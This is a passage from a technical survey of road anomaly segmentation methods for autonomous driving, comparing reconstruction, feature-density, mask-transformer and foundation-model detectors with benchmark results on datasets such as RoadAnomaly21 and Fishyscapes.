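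Void pixels seem to do less harm here than in the void-class method, which has a much lower AP on RoadObstacle21. The comparison network also takes the rebuilt image as input, so it doesn't have to recognize an anomaly from its appearance alone. But the two methods use different segmentation networks, which may explain part of the difference in AP.

SynBoost took about 1.5 seconds per image on a 2017 graphics card, of which segmentation took 1.26 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 21 metres in 1.5 seconds. A version with faster networks took 0.175 seconds, during which the car travels 2.4 metres, but AP on the same validation set fell from 55.1% to 36.0% and mIoU on Cityscapes from 83.5% to 70.6%.

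Di Biase and colleagues list three common causes of failure: scenes unlike a city street, objects that blend into the background, and objects covering only a few pixels. The comparison network works at a quarter of the original width and height, so an obstacle covering 50 pixels in the original image covers about three in the network's input.

### Erasing patches of road

Road inpainting detects obstacles only on the road. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (Lis, Honari and colleagues, 2020) erases a 200 × 200-pixel patch of road and uses an existing inpainting network to fill it in from the surrounding 400 × 400 area. If the patch contained a box, the filled-in patch should show only asphalt. A discrepancy network then compares the inpainted image with the original photograph.

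When a patch covers only part of an obstacle, the inpainting network tends to redraw the missing part. Neighbouring patches therefore overlap by 70%, which makes it more likely that at least one encloses the whole obstacle. The method averages the overlapping results at each pixel, giving more weight to patches centred near it. An obstacle larger than 200 pixels can't fit inside any patch.

To train the discrepancy network, the team pasted small Cityscapes objects, such as people, vehicles and traffic signs, onto the road. They blurred the images and added noise so that the network would not react to every rough surface. They then replaced parts of the method to see which ones mattered, and tested each version on 105 daylight images from six scenes and 55 images from a single snowfall scene:

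| AP | Daylight | Snowfall |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.7% | 55.3% |
| Image rebuilt from labels instead of inpainting | 69.9% | 53.9% |
| Second copy of the photograph instead of inpainting | 81.9% | 31.7% |
| Colour difference instead of the discrepancy network | 15.3% | 28.8% |
| No noise added in training | 77.7% | 65.7% |

In daylight, removing the inpainting lowers the method's score by less than three points. After training on pasted objects, the discrepancy network can evidently recognize most obstacles from the photograph alone, so the method resembles outlier training with familiar objects as the outliers. Replacing the inpainted image with one rebuilt from labels lowers the score by 15 points, so a poor reconstruction is worse than none. Inpainting helps far more in the snow, though that result comes from one scene.

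The method also depends on knowing where the road is. On the Fishyscapes Lost and Found test set, evaluated only on the road, its FPR95 was 1.0% when it was given the true road area and 99.1% when it used a segmentation network's estimate. The network had excluded some obstacles from the road area, and the method doesn't search outside that area. Lis and colleagues argue that this is safe because a car won't drive where it detects no road, but that holds only if the car plans its path with the same road estimate.

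### How the reconstruction methods compare

Chan and colleagues tested all three on their benchmark. The AP, FPR95 and running-time figures below come from their results. They measured running times on the RoadAnomaly21 images.

| AP / FPR95 | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found (validation) | Lost and Found (test, road only) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
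| Image resynthesis | 52.3% / 25.9% | 37.2% / 4.7% | 5.1% / 29.8% | 57.1% / 8.8% | 1.4 |
| SynBoost | 56.4% / 61.9% | 70.3% / 3.1% | 64.9% / 30.9% | 81.8% / 4.6% | 2.1 |
| Road inpainting | Not applicable | 52.6% / 47.1% | Not applicable | 83.0% / 35.7% | Not given |

Image resynthesis has an AP of 57.1% on Lost and Found when only the road is evaluated, but 5.1% on the Fishyscapes version, where the whole street scene is evaluated. The two evaluations use different frames, but the drop is consistent with how the method works, since a generator can draw plausible asphalt from the label "road", but the label "building" gives it almost no information about what a particular façade looks like.

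SynBoost has a higher AP than image resynthesis on all four datasets, but on RoadAnomaly21 it flags more than twice as many normal pixels to reach 95% recall. Many of that dataset's web photographs show scenes unlike a city street, which SynBoost's developers list first among its failure cases.

Road inpainting finds more separate obstacles than one would expect from its pixel scores. At a component threshold of 0.5, it finds 257 of the 388 obstacles in RoadObstacle21, compared with 203 for SynBoost and 211 for maximized entropy, which is trained on COCO outliers. But it also produces 586 false patches, while maximized entropy produces 158.

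### Mahalanobis distance and normalizing flows

Feature methods do not use a reconstructed image. Chan and colleagues apply the Mahalanobis distance to single pixels and model the features of each Cityscapes class with a separate Gaussian distribution. As with whole images, a deviation counts for more in a direction where the class varies little. If the features of road pixels have a standard deviation of 0.1 in one direction and 2 in another, a deviation of 0.5 adds 25 to the squared distance in the first direction and about 0.06 in the second.

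With 19 classes, the calculation avoids the numerical failures that Hendrycks and colleagues encountered with 1,000 classes. However, it was the slowest method in the timing test, at 63.6 seconds per image.

A single Gaussian per class may be too simple a shape for the features of real streets. Blum and colleagues therefore trained a normalizing flow, a network that learns a reversible function $g$ from feature vectors $z$ to vectors with a standard Gaussian distribution. The likelihood of a feature vector is then

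$$\log p(z)=\log\mathcal N\big(g(z);0,I\big)+\log\left|\det\frac{dg}{dz}\right|$$

The first term measures how typical the transformed vector is. The second corrects for how much $g$ stretches or squeezes the space around $z$. The anomaly score is $-\log p(z)$. In one dimension, if familiar features have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, the function could be $g(z)=(z-10)/2$. A feature of 11 becomes 0.5 and gets a score of about 1.7, while a feature of 16 becomes 3 and gets about 6.1. For Gaussian features, this score ranks pixels in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance. A flow can also bend the space, so it can fit distributions with more complicated shapes.

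The flow trains on feature vectors from Cityscapes, about 22 million for a typical layer, and needs neither class labels nor outliers, although choosing the layer required labelled anomalies. The team also combined flows for several layers by subtracting each layer's average score on training data, to make the scores comparable, and taking the smallest result. A pixel then counts as anomalous only if it looks unusual in every layer. This raised AP on Fishyscapes Static from 40.9% to 62.1%. Chan and colleagues list this method as "embedding density" and measured a running time of 10.7 seconds per image.

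### Nearest neighbours and diffusion models

A detector can store the training features and measure how close a new feature is to its nearest neighbours, instead of fitting a distribution. Blum and colleagues tried this with the 20 nearest neighbours and cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two feature vectors. A single layer requires more than 10,000 searches per image, so they used only one layer and stored features from 1,000 of the 2,975 training images.

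The paper's conclusion that flows beat nearest neighbours on every dataset is true of the combined flows. But the single-layer flow had a lower AP than the nearest-neighbour method on three of the four test sets, so much of the advantage comes from combining layers.

On whole images, nearest neighbours did better than the Mahalanobis distance. With one network design, *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) reports an FPR95 of 12.2% for nearest neighbours against 35.9% for the Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10, and 37.3% against 74.6% on CIFAR-100. The features probably explain much of this gap, since SSD+, which also uses a Mahalanobis distance but on a network trained differently, reached 16.2% and 43.4% on the two datasets.

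*Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) brought nearest-neighbour search back to the pixel level with a method called cDNP. DOoD, another pixel-level detector, uses a diffusion model instead of a flow. The model learns to remove random noise from familiar features and should do so less accurately for unfamiliar ones. This gives an anomaly score without a reversible function or a search through stored features.

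### When the appearance changes but the classes do not

A feature can be unusual because the object is unknown or because a known surface looks different. A density score doesn't separate the two cases. The first sign of trouble came from Fishyscapes Web, where Blum and colleagues changed the way they blended objects into the scenes between two editions:

| AP on Fishyscapes Web | March 2019 | June 2019 |
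|---|---|---|
| Combined flows | 78.9% | 41.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 50.4% | 36.5% |
| Softmax entropy | 23.6% | 23.8% |
| Dropout | 52.1% | 54.7% |
| Void class | 52.9% | 56.8% |

The flows had apparently been detecting traces of the pasting, such as unnatural sharpness, which the new blur removed. The objects also changed, but harder objects would probably have lowered the other scores too, and those rose slightly.

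Real roads caused a larger drop:

| AP / FPR95 | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found (validation) | Lost and Found (test, road only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.0% / 87.0% | 20.9% / 13.1% | 32.9% / 8.7% | 55.0% / 12.9% |
| Flow | 37.5% / 70.8% | 0.8% / 46.4% | 8.9% / 42.2% | 61.7% / 10.4% |

The flow has an AP of 61.7% on Lost and Found, which shows mostly smooth German roads. On the more varied roads of RoadObstacle21, its AP is 0.8%, compared with 0.3% for a random score. At a component threshold of 0.5, it finds 144 of the 388 obstacles there, more than twice as many as the MSP, but it also produces 11,037 false patches, about 34 per image. Chan and colleagues attribute the poor results of both feature methods to domain shift. The Mahalanobis distance has the lowest FPR95 of the ten methods they tested on the Fishyscapes images, but its AP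 is below the MSP's on the worldwide photographs of RoadAnomaly21.

A detector trained on outliers showed a similar effect on the snowfall images of Lis and colleagues. This network, which has a separate outlier output and was trained on ImageNet crops pasted into street scenes, had an AP of 70.8% in daylight and 0.7% in the snow. Image resynthesis fell from 34.5% to 19.2%, and road inpainting from 84.7% to 55.3%. Inpainting has an advantage here because it fills each patch from the same photograph. If snow covers the whole road, the filled-in patch shows snow too, and only the obstacle is missing.

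## Scoring whole masks instead of single pixels

The segmentation networks behind the earlier detectors mostly classify each pixel separately. From late 2022, several teams built anomaly detectors on mask transformers, which propose regions of the image and classify each region as a whole. The main methods all use a mask transformer called Mask2Former, but differ in how they train it and how they turn its output into an anomaly score.

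### How a mask transformer labels an image

Mask2Former has a fixed number of queries, usually 100. A query is a learned vector that picks out one region of the image. For each image, query $n$ produces a mask $M_n(x)$, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly pixel $x$ belongs to its region. It also produces a class distribution $P_n$ for the whole region, over the known classes and an extra "no object" class. To label the pixels, the network adds up the votes for each known class $k$:

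$$L_k(x)=\sum_n P_n(k)\,M_n(x)$$

Each pixel is assigned the class with the largest total. The totals leave out "no object", and the mask values at a pixel don't have to add up to one. All 19 totals can therefore be close to zero on a sofa, whereas softmax probabilities over 19 classes always add up to one.

In training, an algorithm matches each class in the image to one query, which learns to outline that class. Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022) found in *RbA* that a single query makes almost every confident prediction of a given class. When they hid all the other queries, the network segmented most classes about as well as before, and did worse only on rare classes such as train, truck and bus. The queries thus behave much like separate yes-or-no classifiers, each for one class.

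### A border and a sofa

Three anomaly scores follow from these outputs:

$$s_{\text{MaxLogit}}=-\max_k L_k,\qquad s_{\text{RbA}}=-\sum_k\tanh L_k,\qquad s_{\text{EAM}}=-\sum_n M_n\max_k P_n(k)$$

Nayal and colleagues proposed the score RbA, short for "rejected by all". Grcić, Šarić and Šegvić (2023) introduced EAM in *On Advantages of Mask-level Recognition for Outlier-aware Segmentation*.

Suppose an image that includes a sofa has two masks, one with a 98% probability of road and the other with a 98% probability of car, and neither covers the sofa.

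| Pixel | Road mask | Car mask | MaxLogit | RbA | EAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the road | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.97 | −0.76 | −0.98 |
| Border between car and road | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.49 | −0.91 | −0.98 |
| Sofa | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

All three scores rank the sofa as the most anomalous. MaxLogit still ranks the border as more anomalous than the road, because it counts only one of the two half-votes. RbA and EAM count both, so they rank the border as no more anomalous than the road.

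The maps are also smoother because all the pixels in a region share one class decision, whereas a pixel network would give a crack or a wet patch in the road its own class probabilities. The masks have fairly sharp edges. *Maskomaly* (Ackermann and Sakaridis, 2023) reports that on RoadAnomaly, 93% of the values in confidently classified masks were at most 0.1, and 80% of the rest were at least 0.9.

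### RbA

Nayal and colleagues treat each class total as the output of a separate classifier. If at most one class can be right, the probability that none is right is one minus the sum of the class probabilities. RbA drops the constant one and uses tanh to keep each class's contribution below one.

Grouping pixels by their votes revealed four patterns. Pixels on known objects get one strong vote, and those on unknown objects get almost none. Border pixels get two moderate votes, and ambiguous background gets several weak ones. For a pixel with four votes of 0.25, MaxLogit gives −0.25, not far from the sofa's −0.10, but RbA gives −0.98. RbA's lower score removes false alarms in the background, but an unknown object that weakly resembles four known classes would look normal too.

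RbA can also train on outliers. For pixels of COCO objects pasted into Cityscapes scenes, it adds the loss

$$\ell_{\text{RbA}}=\max(0,\,\alpha-s_{\text{RbA}})^2$$

with $\alpha=5$. Since the score is never positive, the loss never reaches zero and keeps pushing the votes for known classes down. The team used only 300 COCO images and retrained 0.21% of the network's parameters. Cityscapes mIoU stayed at about 82%.

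The paper also applied older scores to the same network, which has a Swin-B backbone (a type of vision transformer):

| AP / FPR95 | Outlier training | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes Lost and Found (validation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | No | 77.3% / 16.9% | 58.5% / 22.1% |
| RbA | No | 78.5% / 11.8% | 61.0% / 10.6% |
| PEBAL | Yes | 79.0% / 7.2% | 62.7% / 25.6% |
| DenseHybrid | Yes | 78.6% / 12.3% | 36.9% / 21.1% |
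| RbA | Yes | 85.4% / 6.9% | 70.8% / 6.3% |

Without outlier training, RbA's AP is only one to three points higher than MaxLogit's. Its main advantage is fewer false alarms at high recall, as the border example suggests. AP depends far more on the network than on the score, since MaxLogit reached only 24.4% on RoadAnomaly with an older pixel network. PEBAL's training lowered mIoU by seven points here.

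### How much of the gain comes from the masks

The older pixel networks also had older backbones, so the improvement could come from either change. Nayal and colleagues tested RbA with several backbones on RoadAnomaly:

| Backbone | AP / FPR95 without outliers | AP / FPR95 with outliers |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet38 | 21.6% / 90.0% | 52.0% / 43.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 38.1% / 82.7% | 61.9% / 37.2% |
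| Mix Transformer | 65.7% / 24.6% | 78.1% / 12.4% |
| Swin-B | 78.5% / 11.8% | 85.4% / 6.9% |

With WideResNet38 and no outliers, the mask network does no better than MaxLogit did on a pixel network, so a mask transformer needs good features before its scores are of much use. The masks still contribute something, since even the simplest mask score did better than a version of the network in which Grcić and colleagues replaced the mask part with ordinary pixel predictions.

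A network that is better at outlining known objects can still be worse at finding unknown ones. Mask2Former normally refines its queries in nine layers, but RbA uses one. According to *Supplementary Material for “RbA”* (2023), extra layers make masks more accurate and raise mIoU, but they also make class predictions less accurate and anomaly detection worse.

### EAM and pasted void

The simplest score that Grcić and colleagues tried flags a pixel if no mask covers it, whatever the masks' classes. EAM also weights each mask by the probability of its most likely class. If a mask fully covers a sofa but its most likely class has a probability of only 40%, it contributes −0.40, so the sofa still scores as more anomalous than a road at −0.98.

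Training on outliers needs no new loss. The team pastes objects from ADE20K, a general collection of images with outlined objects, into street scenes and labels them void. The existing loss then penalizes any mask that includes them. Labeling them void would have no effect in an ordinary pixel network, whose loss skips void pixels.

### Mask2Anomaly

In *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation*, Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2023) found that plain Mask2Former detected anomalies poorly. They used the score $f=1-\max_k L_k$, which ranks pixels exactly as MaxLogit does. With a ResNet-50 backbone, Mask2Former reached an AP of 10.6% on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images, whereas Nayal and colleagues measured 58.5% with Swin-B and a single decoder layer. Rai, Cermelli and colleagues' method, Mask2Anomaly, changes the network in three ways.

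Global masked attention concerns how queries gather information from the image. In Mask2Former, each query looks only at pixels inside the mask it predicted in the previous layer. An unknown object outside every mask is then largely ignored. Mask2Anomaly adds a separate look at the pixels outside the mask:

$$X_{\text{out}}=\text{softmax}(B^F+QK^\top)V+\text{softmax}(B^B+QK^\top)V+X_{\text{in}}$$

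$X$ is the query features, $Q$ is computed from them, and $K$ and $V$ come from the image. $B^F$ is 0 inside the previous mask and −∞ outside, which gives outside pixels no weight in the left-hand softmax. $B^B$ does the reverse. Because each softmax sums to one separately, a large background can't take attention weight away from a small foreground object.

The contrastive loss then trains the network on COCO objects pasted into street scenes. It pushes $f$ towards 0 on known pixels and above a margin $m=0.75$ on the pasted ones:

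$$\ell=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 f^2&\text{known pixel}\\[2pt]\tfrac12\max(0,\,m-f)^2&\text{outlier pixel}\end{cases}$$

(The paper prints $-\max_k L_k$ in place of $f$, presumably by mistake, since that would penalize correctly recognized pixels.) Unlike RbA's loss, this loss stops penalizing an outlier once its score passes the margin.

The last change, mask refinement, sets the anomaly score to zero wherever the network predicts a background class other than road, such as sky, building or vegetation. This relies on unknown objects being countable things, usually on the road. It removes many false alarms, but a deer that the network labels "vegetation" would also score zero.

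| Fishyscapes Lost and Found (validation) | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Mask2Former | 10.6% | 89.4% |
| With global masked attention | 32.4% | 26.0% |
| With contrastive training as well | 69.0% | 24.1% |
| With mask refinement as well | 69.4% | 9.5% |

Most of the AP comes from training on outliers. Rai and colleagues used these same images to choose settings such as the margin. On the benchmark's test images, the AP is 46.0%, about the same as DenseHybrid's 47.1%. The final network has a slightly higher Cityscapes mIoU than plain Mask2Former (78.9% against 77.4%), so detecting anomalies doesn't make it worse at segmenting the known classes.

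### Maskomaly

Maskomaly leaves a trained Mask2Former unchanged. Ackermann and Sakaridis noticed that some queries regularly outline unknown objects and classify them as "no object", and that ordinary segmentation throws these masks away. Their method combines a score for being outside every known mask with a score for being inside one of these discarded masks:

$$s=0.6\,\min_{n\in I}\Big(1-M_n\max_k P_n(k)\Big)+0.4\,\max_{n\in A}M_n\,P_n(\varnothing)$$

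$I$ contains the masks of known classes, $A$ the masks that tend to cover anomalies, and $\varnothing$ means "no object". Where two known masks overlap, the method sets the left-hand score to almost zero, which removes the border.

In the earlier example, suppose a discarded mask covers the sofa with a strength of 0.9 and a 95% probability of "no object". The sofa then scores 0.88, the road 0.02 and the border close to zero.

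The method needs labelled anomalies, although Ackermann and Sakaridis call it zero-shot because it needs no further training. They chose the queries in $A$ by how well their masks overlapped the anomalies in the ten RoadAnomaly21 validation images, which Chan and colleagues advise against using for tuning. They used the same images to find queries that cover ambiguous ground and added these to $I$. Together, the two choices raise the AP on the RoadAnomaly21 test set from 58.4% to 93.4%.

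Maskomaly does less well on some other datasets. Its AP is 69.5% on the Fishyscapes Static validation images, below EAM's 87.3%, and 23.5% on StreetHazards, though its network was never trained on the simulator's images.

Ackermann and Sakaridis also measured how much the choice of threshold matters. On RoadAnomaly, maximized entropy had a higher AP than Maskomaly (79.7% against 70.9%), but its pixel F1 stayed above 60% over only a quarter of the possible thresholds, against two thirds for Maskomaly. A wide range makes it easier to pick a usable threshold in advance. However, stretching the scale of the scores around a good threshold would also widen the range, without improving the detector.

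### Results on SegmentMeIfYouCan

The figures below are AP, FPR95 and averaged component F1. "Mapillary" marks networks also trained on street scenes from Mapillary Vistas. The component F1 for the two Mapillary entries comes from Ackermann and Sakaridis, and the other figures come from each method's own paper or supplement.

| Method and backbone | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|
| **Without outlier training** | | |
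| EAM, Swin-L | 76.3% / 93.9% / not given | 66.9% / 17.9% / not given |
| RbA, Swin-B | 86.1% / 15.9% / 42.0% | 87.8% / 3.3% / 50.4% |
| Maskomaly, Swin-L | 93.4% / 6.9% / 49.9% | Not given |
| **With outlier training** | | |
| Mask2Anomaly, ResNet-50 | 88.7% / 14.6% / 48.6% | 93.3% / 0.2% / 69.8% |
| RbA, Swin-B | 90.9% / 11.6% / 46.8% | 91.8% / 0.5% / 60.9% |
| RbA, Swin-B, Mapillary | 94.5% / 4.6% / 51.9% | 93.7% / 0.15% / not given |
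| EAM, Swin-L, Mapillary | 93.8% / 4.1% / 60.9% | 92.9% / 0.5% / not given |

The best pixel method in the original test, maximized entropy, had an AP of about 85% on both tracks. Nayal and colleagues list its component F1 as 28.7% on RoadAnomaly21 and 48.5% on RoadObstacle21, somewhat lower than Chan and colleagues first reported. The mask methods improve component F1 more than AP on RoadAnomaly21, which suggests that they find more whole objects. But using masks doesn't guarantee this, since plain Mask2Former with ResNet-50 has a component F1 of 15.3% on RoadAnomaly21 and 4.8% on RoadObstacle21.

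The extra street scenes make the effect of outlier training look larger than it is. Shoeb and colleagues list an AP of 95.1% for RbA with outliers on RoadObstacle21, but according to the supplement, that network uses the larger Swin-L backbone and was trained on Mapillary. When both versions use Swin-B and only Cityscapes street scenes, outliers raise the AP from 87.8% to 91.8%. EAM's large improvement has the same problem, since only its version with outliers was trained on Mapillary.

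Mask methods were still competitive in late 2025, but other methods also performed well. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) lists OoDDINO first on RoadAnomaly with an AP of 95.2%, and RbA second with 90.3%, ahead of the feature-based cDNP (85.6%) and Mask2Anomaly (79.7%). *OoDDINO* (2025) names the pixel method RPL as its baseline. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still compares its own method, which adds the image-text model CLIP, with RbA and Maskomaly.

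### When a known mask takes in the unknown object

These scores depend on the masks of known classes not covering the unknown object. If the car mask in the example covers the sofa with a strength of 0.95, RbA gives the sofa about −0.75 and EAM about −0.95, nearly the same as ordinary road. Because the masks are smooth, a mask detector is then likely to miss the whole sofa, while a pixel detector might still flag parts of it.

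On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, Ackermann and Sakaridis found more than half of the anomalous pixels inside masks of known classes. Grcić and colleagues found that some anomalous pixels in the same dataset barely belonged to any mask, while many others belonged to one with high confidence.

The split also helps explain EAM's odd result on RoadAnomaly21 when trained without outliers. It flags 20% of the normal pixels when the threshold is set to catch 90% of the anomalous ones, but 93.9% when the threshold is set to catch 95%. More than one in twenty anomalous pixels therefore get anomaly scores as low as those of almost anything normal in the scene.

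The problem appears in the RbA supplement, where RbA mistakes distant animals for pedestrians and misses parts of tractors and boats, which resemble known vehicles. It also labels a toy car on the road "car", which is arguably correct. If so, the toy is an obstacle but not an anomaly, and an anomaly detector is not suited to finding it.

Maskomaly partly solves this problem. If a discarded mask and the car mask both cover the sofa, the sofa still scores 0.38, well above the road's 0.02. Outlier training trains the model to keep known masks off unfamiliar objects, but even with this training, EAM has an FPR95 of 39.2% on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found test set, compared with 6.2% for the pixel-based DenseHybrid. EAM has the higher AP (63.5% against 43.9%), so it ranks most anomalous pixels better but gives some of them very low scores.

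### Telling two unknown objects apart

A map that marks a flock of sheep as one anomalous area doesn't show how many animals there are or which one is about to move. Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues built the OoDIS benchmark, which has 787 test images, by relabelling existing datasets object by object. OoDIS's *Leaderboard* gives planning and object tracking as reasons to separate objects. In RoadAnomaly21, relabelling turned 262 connected patches into 739 separate objects, because some images show several dozen sheep.

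The main metric is instance-level AP, which differs from the AP for pixels. A detector submits a set of masks, each with a confidence. A mask counts as correct if its IoU with a true object reaches a threshold $t$, and varying the confidence gives a precision-recall curve with area $\text{AP}_t$. The final score averages ten thresholds:

$$\text{AP}=\frac1{10}\sum_{t\in\{50,55,\dots,95\}}\text{AP}_t$$

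OoDIS counts each object equally and includes objects as small as 10 pixels. If a detector covers three touching sheep of equal area exactly, but with a single mask, its pixel scores and component F1 are perfect. The mask's IoU with each sheep is only one third, so OoDIS counts three missed objects and a false alarm.

Nekrasov and colleagues tested three methods. U3HS uses no outlier data and groups uncertain pixels by learned features that should be similar within one object. Mask2Anomaly treats each connected patch of high scores as an object and filters out likely false alarms. UGainS picks points in the areas that RbA flags and uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general segmentation model, to outline the object at each point.

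| Instance AP / AP50 | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGainS | 11.4% / 19.2% | 27.2% / 46.5% | 27.1% / 45.8% | 25.2% / 42.8% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 4.8% / 9.0% | 17.2% / 28.4% | 11.7% / 23.6% | 13.7% / 24.3% |
| U3HS | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.2% / 0.6% | 0.2% / 0.7% | 0.2% / 0.6% |

Mask2Anomaly has a pixel AP of 88.7% on RoadAnomaly21 but an instance AP of 4.8%. Connected patches can't separate animals that touch, and in the example images Mask2Anomaly merges neighbouring objects. UGainS separates them better but produces many false objects.

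The ranking also depends on object size. On objects under 1,000 pixels, UGainS has an instance AP of 8.5% and Mask2Anomaly 1.3%. On objects over 10,000 pixels, Mask2Anomaly leads with 32.2% to UGainS's 17.4%. UGainS may fall behind on large objects because SAM can outline part of an object instead of the whole, but Nekrasov and colleagues don't test this.

These scores date from 2024, and newer methods may do better. Work on the task has since spread to 3D. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, describes one called Spotting the Unexpected, in which detectors must find separate unknown objects in 3D traffic scenes.

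## Using pretrained vision-language and other foundation models

UGainS separates touching sheep using the Segment Anything Model, which learned to outline objects from images far more varied than street scenes. Other road anomaly detectors also use foundation models, which are large networks trained on large, general datasets, often from the web, before being adapted to a particular task.

CLIP links images with text. It has one encoder for images and one for phrases, and it trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet until matching pairs had similar vectors. To classify an image with vector $v$, CLIP compares it with a list of phrases with vectors $t_k$:

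$$p_k=\frac{\exp(\cos(v,t_k)/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\cos(v,t_j)/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. A developer can change the list of phrases without retraining, but the softmax still divides all the probability among the phrases on the list.

DINOv2 learned from images alone and produces a feature vector for each small patch of an image. Segment Anything takes a prompt, such as a point or a box, and outlines the object there without naming it. Neither model contains the Cityscapes class list, so a detector needs another component to decide what counts as unknown.

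### What better features add

In *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects*, Nayal, Shoeb and Güney (2024) compared three encoders within the same detector, which they call UEM. They froze each encoder, so training didn't change its weights.

| Frozen encoder | Pretraining | Cityscapes mIoU | RoadAnomaly AP / FPR95 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found (validation) AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
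| Swin-B | Labelled images | 81.6% | 65.4% / 28.0% | 43.5% / 18.9% |
| CLIP | Images with text | 77.8% | 87.8% / 10.8% | 55.8% / 4.1% |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 82.8% | 92.9% / 9.0% | 79.0% / 1.6% |

(The paper gives the last AP as 64.0% in one table and 79.0% in three others.)

Swin-B and DINOv2 segment the known classes almost equally well, but DINOv2's AP on RoadAnomaly is 27 points higher. CLIP is the worst at segmenting the known classes but finds unknown objects better than Swin-B. Nayal and colleagues attribute these gains to the larger and more varied data used to pretrain DINOv2 and CLIP. Freezing the backbone may also put Swin-B at a disadvantage, since RbA reached 78.5% AP on RoadAnomaly using a Swin-B mask network trained without outlier data.

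UEM trains in two stages. The first trains an ordinary decoder and classifier on Cityscapes, using the frozen encoder's features. The second freezes those as well and trains a small module on street scenes with pasted COCO objects. The module estimates how likely a pixel is under an outlier distribution, $\tilde p_{\text{out}}$, and under a general distribution of known things, $\tilde p_{\text{in}}$. The anomaly score combines their ratio with the classifier's largest logit:

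$$s_{\text{UEM}}=\log\tilde p_{\text{out}}-\log\tilde p_{\text{in}}-\max_k f_k$$

This is MaxLogit plus a correction. Suppose a patch of gravel has a largest logit of 4, and an unknown object that resembles a car has 9. MaxLogit ranks the gravel as more anomalous. If the module estimates that the gravel is 50 times likelier to be known and the object is 100 times likelier to be an outlier, the scores become −7.9 and −4.4, and the object correctly ranks as more anomalous. Nayal and colleagues justify the formula by treating the module and the classifier as independent evidence, but that assumption is doubtful because both use the same frozen features.

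The module adds 788,000 parameters to a network of 101 million and leaves the class labels unchanged. Outlier training still improves results when the network uses DINOv2 features. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, a score that needs no outlier training has an AP of 15.0%, compared with 63.5% for the outlier distribution alone and 79.0% for the full ratio.

Nayal and colleagues also tested two older methods, PEBAL and RbA, with DINOv2 features. PEBAL's AP rose from 45.1% to 93.0% on RoadAnomaly, slightly above UEM's, but fell from 58.8% to 51.1% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. RbA, whose developers designed its score for masks, gained four points of AP on RoadAnomaly and lost 21 on Fishyscapes. The encoder can account for almost all of UEM's lead over PEBAL on RoadAnomaly, but not on Fishyscapes.

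### PixOOD and a threshold without anomalies

*PixOOD* (Vojíř, Šochman and Matas, 2025) uses frozen DINOv2 features without any outlier training. It reduces each patch to two numbers. The first is a class logit from a small network trained on the known classes, and the second is the distance to the nearest of several stored examples of that class. Each class needs several examples because its parts look different, as a car's wheels and windscreen do.

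In this two-number space, PixOOD models known patches with a Gaussian distribution and unknown patches with a very wide one, then takes the ratio of the two densities. It converts this ratio into a score based on false alarms, so that a threshold of 0.95, for example, flags 5% of the known training patches. A developer can therefore choose a threshold without labelled anomalies, which FPR95 and the best-F1 threshold require. The 5% rate would hold on a new road only if its surface gave features like those of the training roads.

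### VL-Anomaly

In *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, He, Tang and colleagues (2026) add text to Mask2Anomaly, the mask transformer that trains on COCO outliers. They designed their method, VL-Anomaly, to stop detectors from flagging clouds and trees as anomalies, since these have known labels but vary in appearance.

The system takes an image and the names of the 19 Cityscapes classes. In the last round of training, the team froze both CLIP and the segmentation network, which has a ResNet-50 backbone. They trained an "aligner" that maps the segmentation network's features into CLIP's text space, first for pixels and then for whole masks. They also replaced hand-written prompts with learned ones, each made of 16 trainable vectors followed by the class name. The loss is lower when a road pixel's mapped features are closer to the "road" prompt than to the other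 18.

At test time, each class gets three numbers at each pixel: the segmentation network's confidence $C_k$, the similarity $T_k$ between the aligned features and the class prompt, and CLIP's similarity $I_k$ between the image and the prompt. The score is

$$s=1-\max_k\,(0.7\,C_k+0.2\,T_k+0.1\,I_k)$$

Suppose the network assigns a confidence of 0.4 to a pixel on an odd-looking tree and to a pixel on a sofa. Both score 0.6 by confidence alone. If text similarity is 0.9 for the tree and 0.2 for the sofa, and $I_k$ is 0.25 for both, the combined scores are 0.52 for the tree and 0.66 for the sofa.

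CLIP computes $I_k$ once for the whole image, so every pixel gets the same value for a given class and $I_k$ can't help locate the sofa. Adding $I_k$ lowered the AP on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation set from 69.7% to 69.5%, the FPR95 from 9.2% to 8.4%, and the speed from 7.9 to 6.7 images per second.

He and colleagues report a large gain on that set, from an AP of 46.0% for Mask2Anomaly to 69.5%. But 46.0% is the figure Rai and colleagues published for the hidden test images. On the validation images, they reported an AP of 69.4% and an FPR95 of 9.5%, almost the same as VL-Anomaly's 69.5% and 8.4%. He and colleagues say they reproduced the baseline without its mask refinement, so their getting 46.0% as well could be a coincidence. But most of the gain probably comes from comparing results on different images. Component F1 also hardly changes, rising from 48.6% to 48.7% on RoadAnomaly21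 and from 69.8% to 70.1% on RoadObstacle21.

### Gaps in the road, checked with CLIP

In *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, Yan and Elger train nothing. They take a finished Mask2Former with a Swin-L backbone, freeze it and process its output in four steps:

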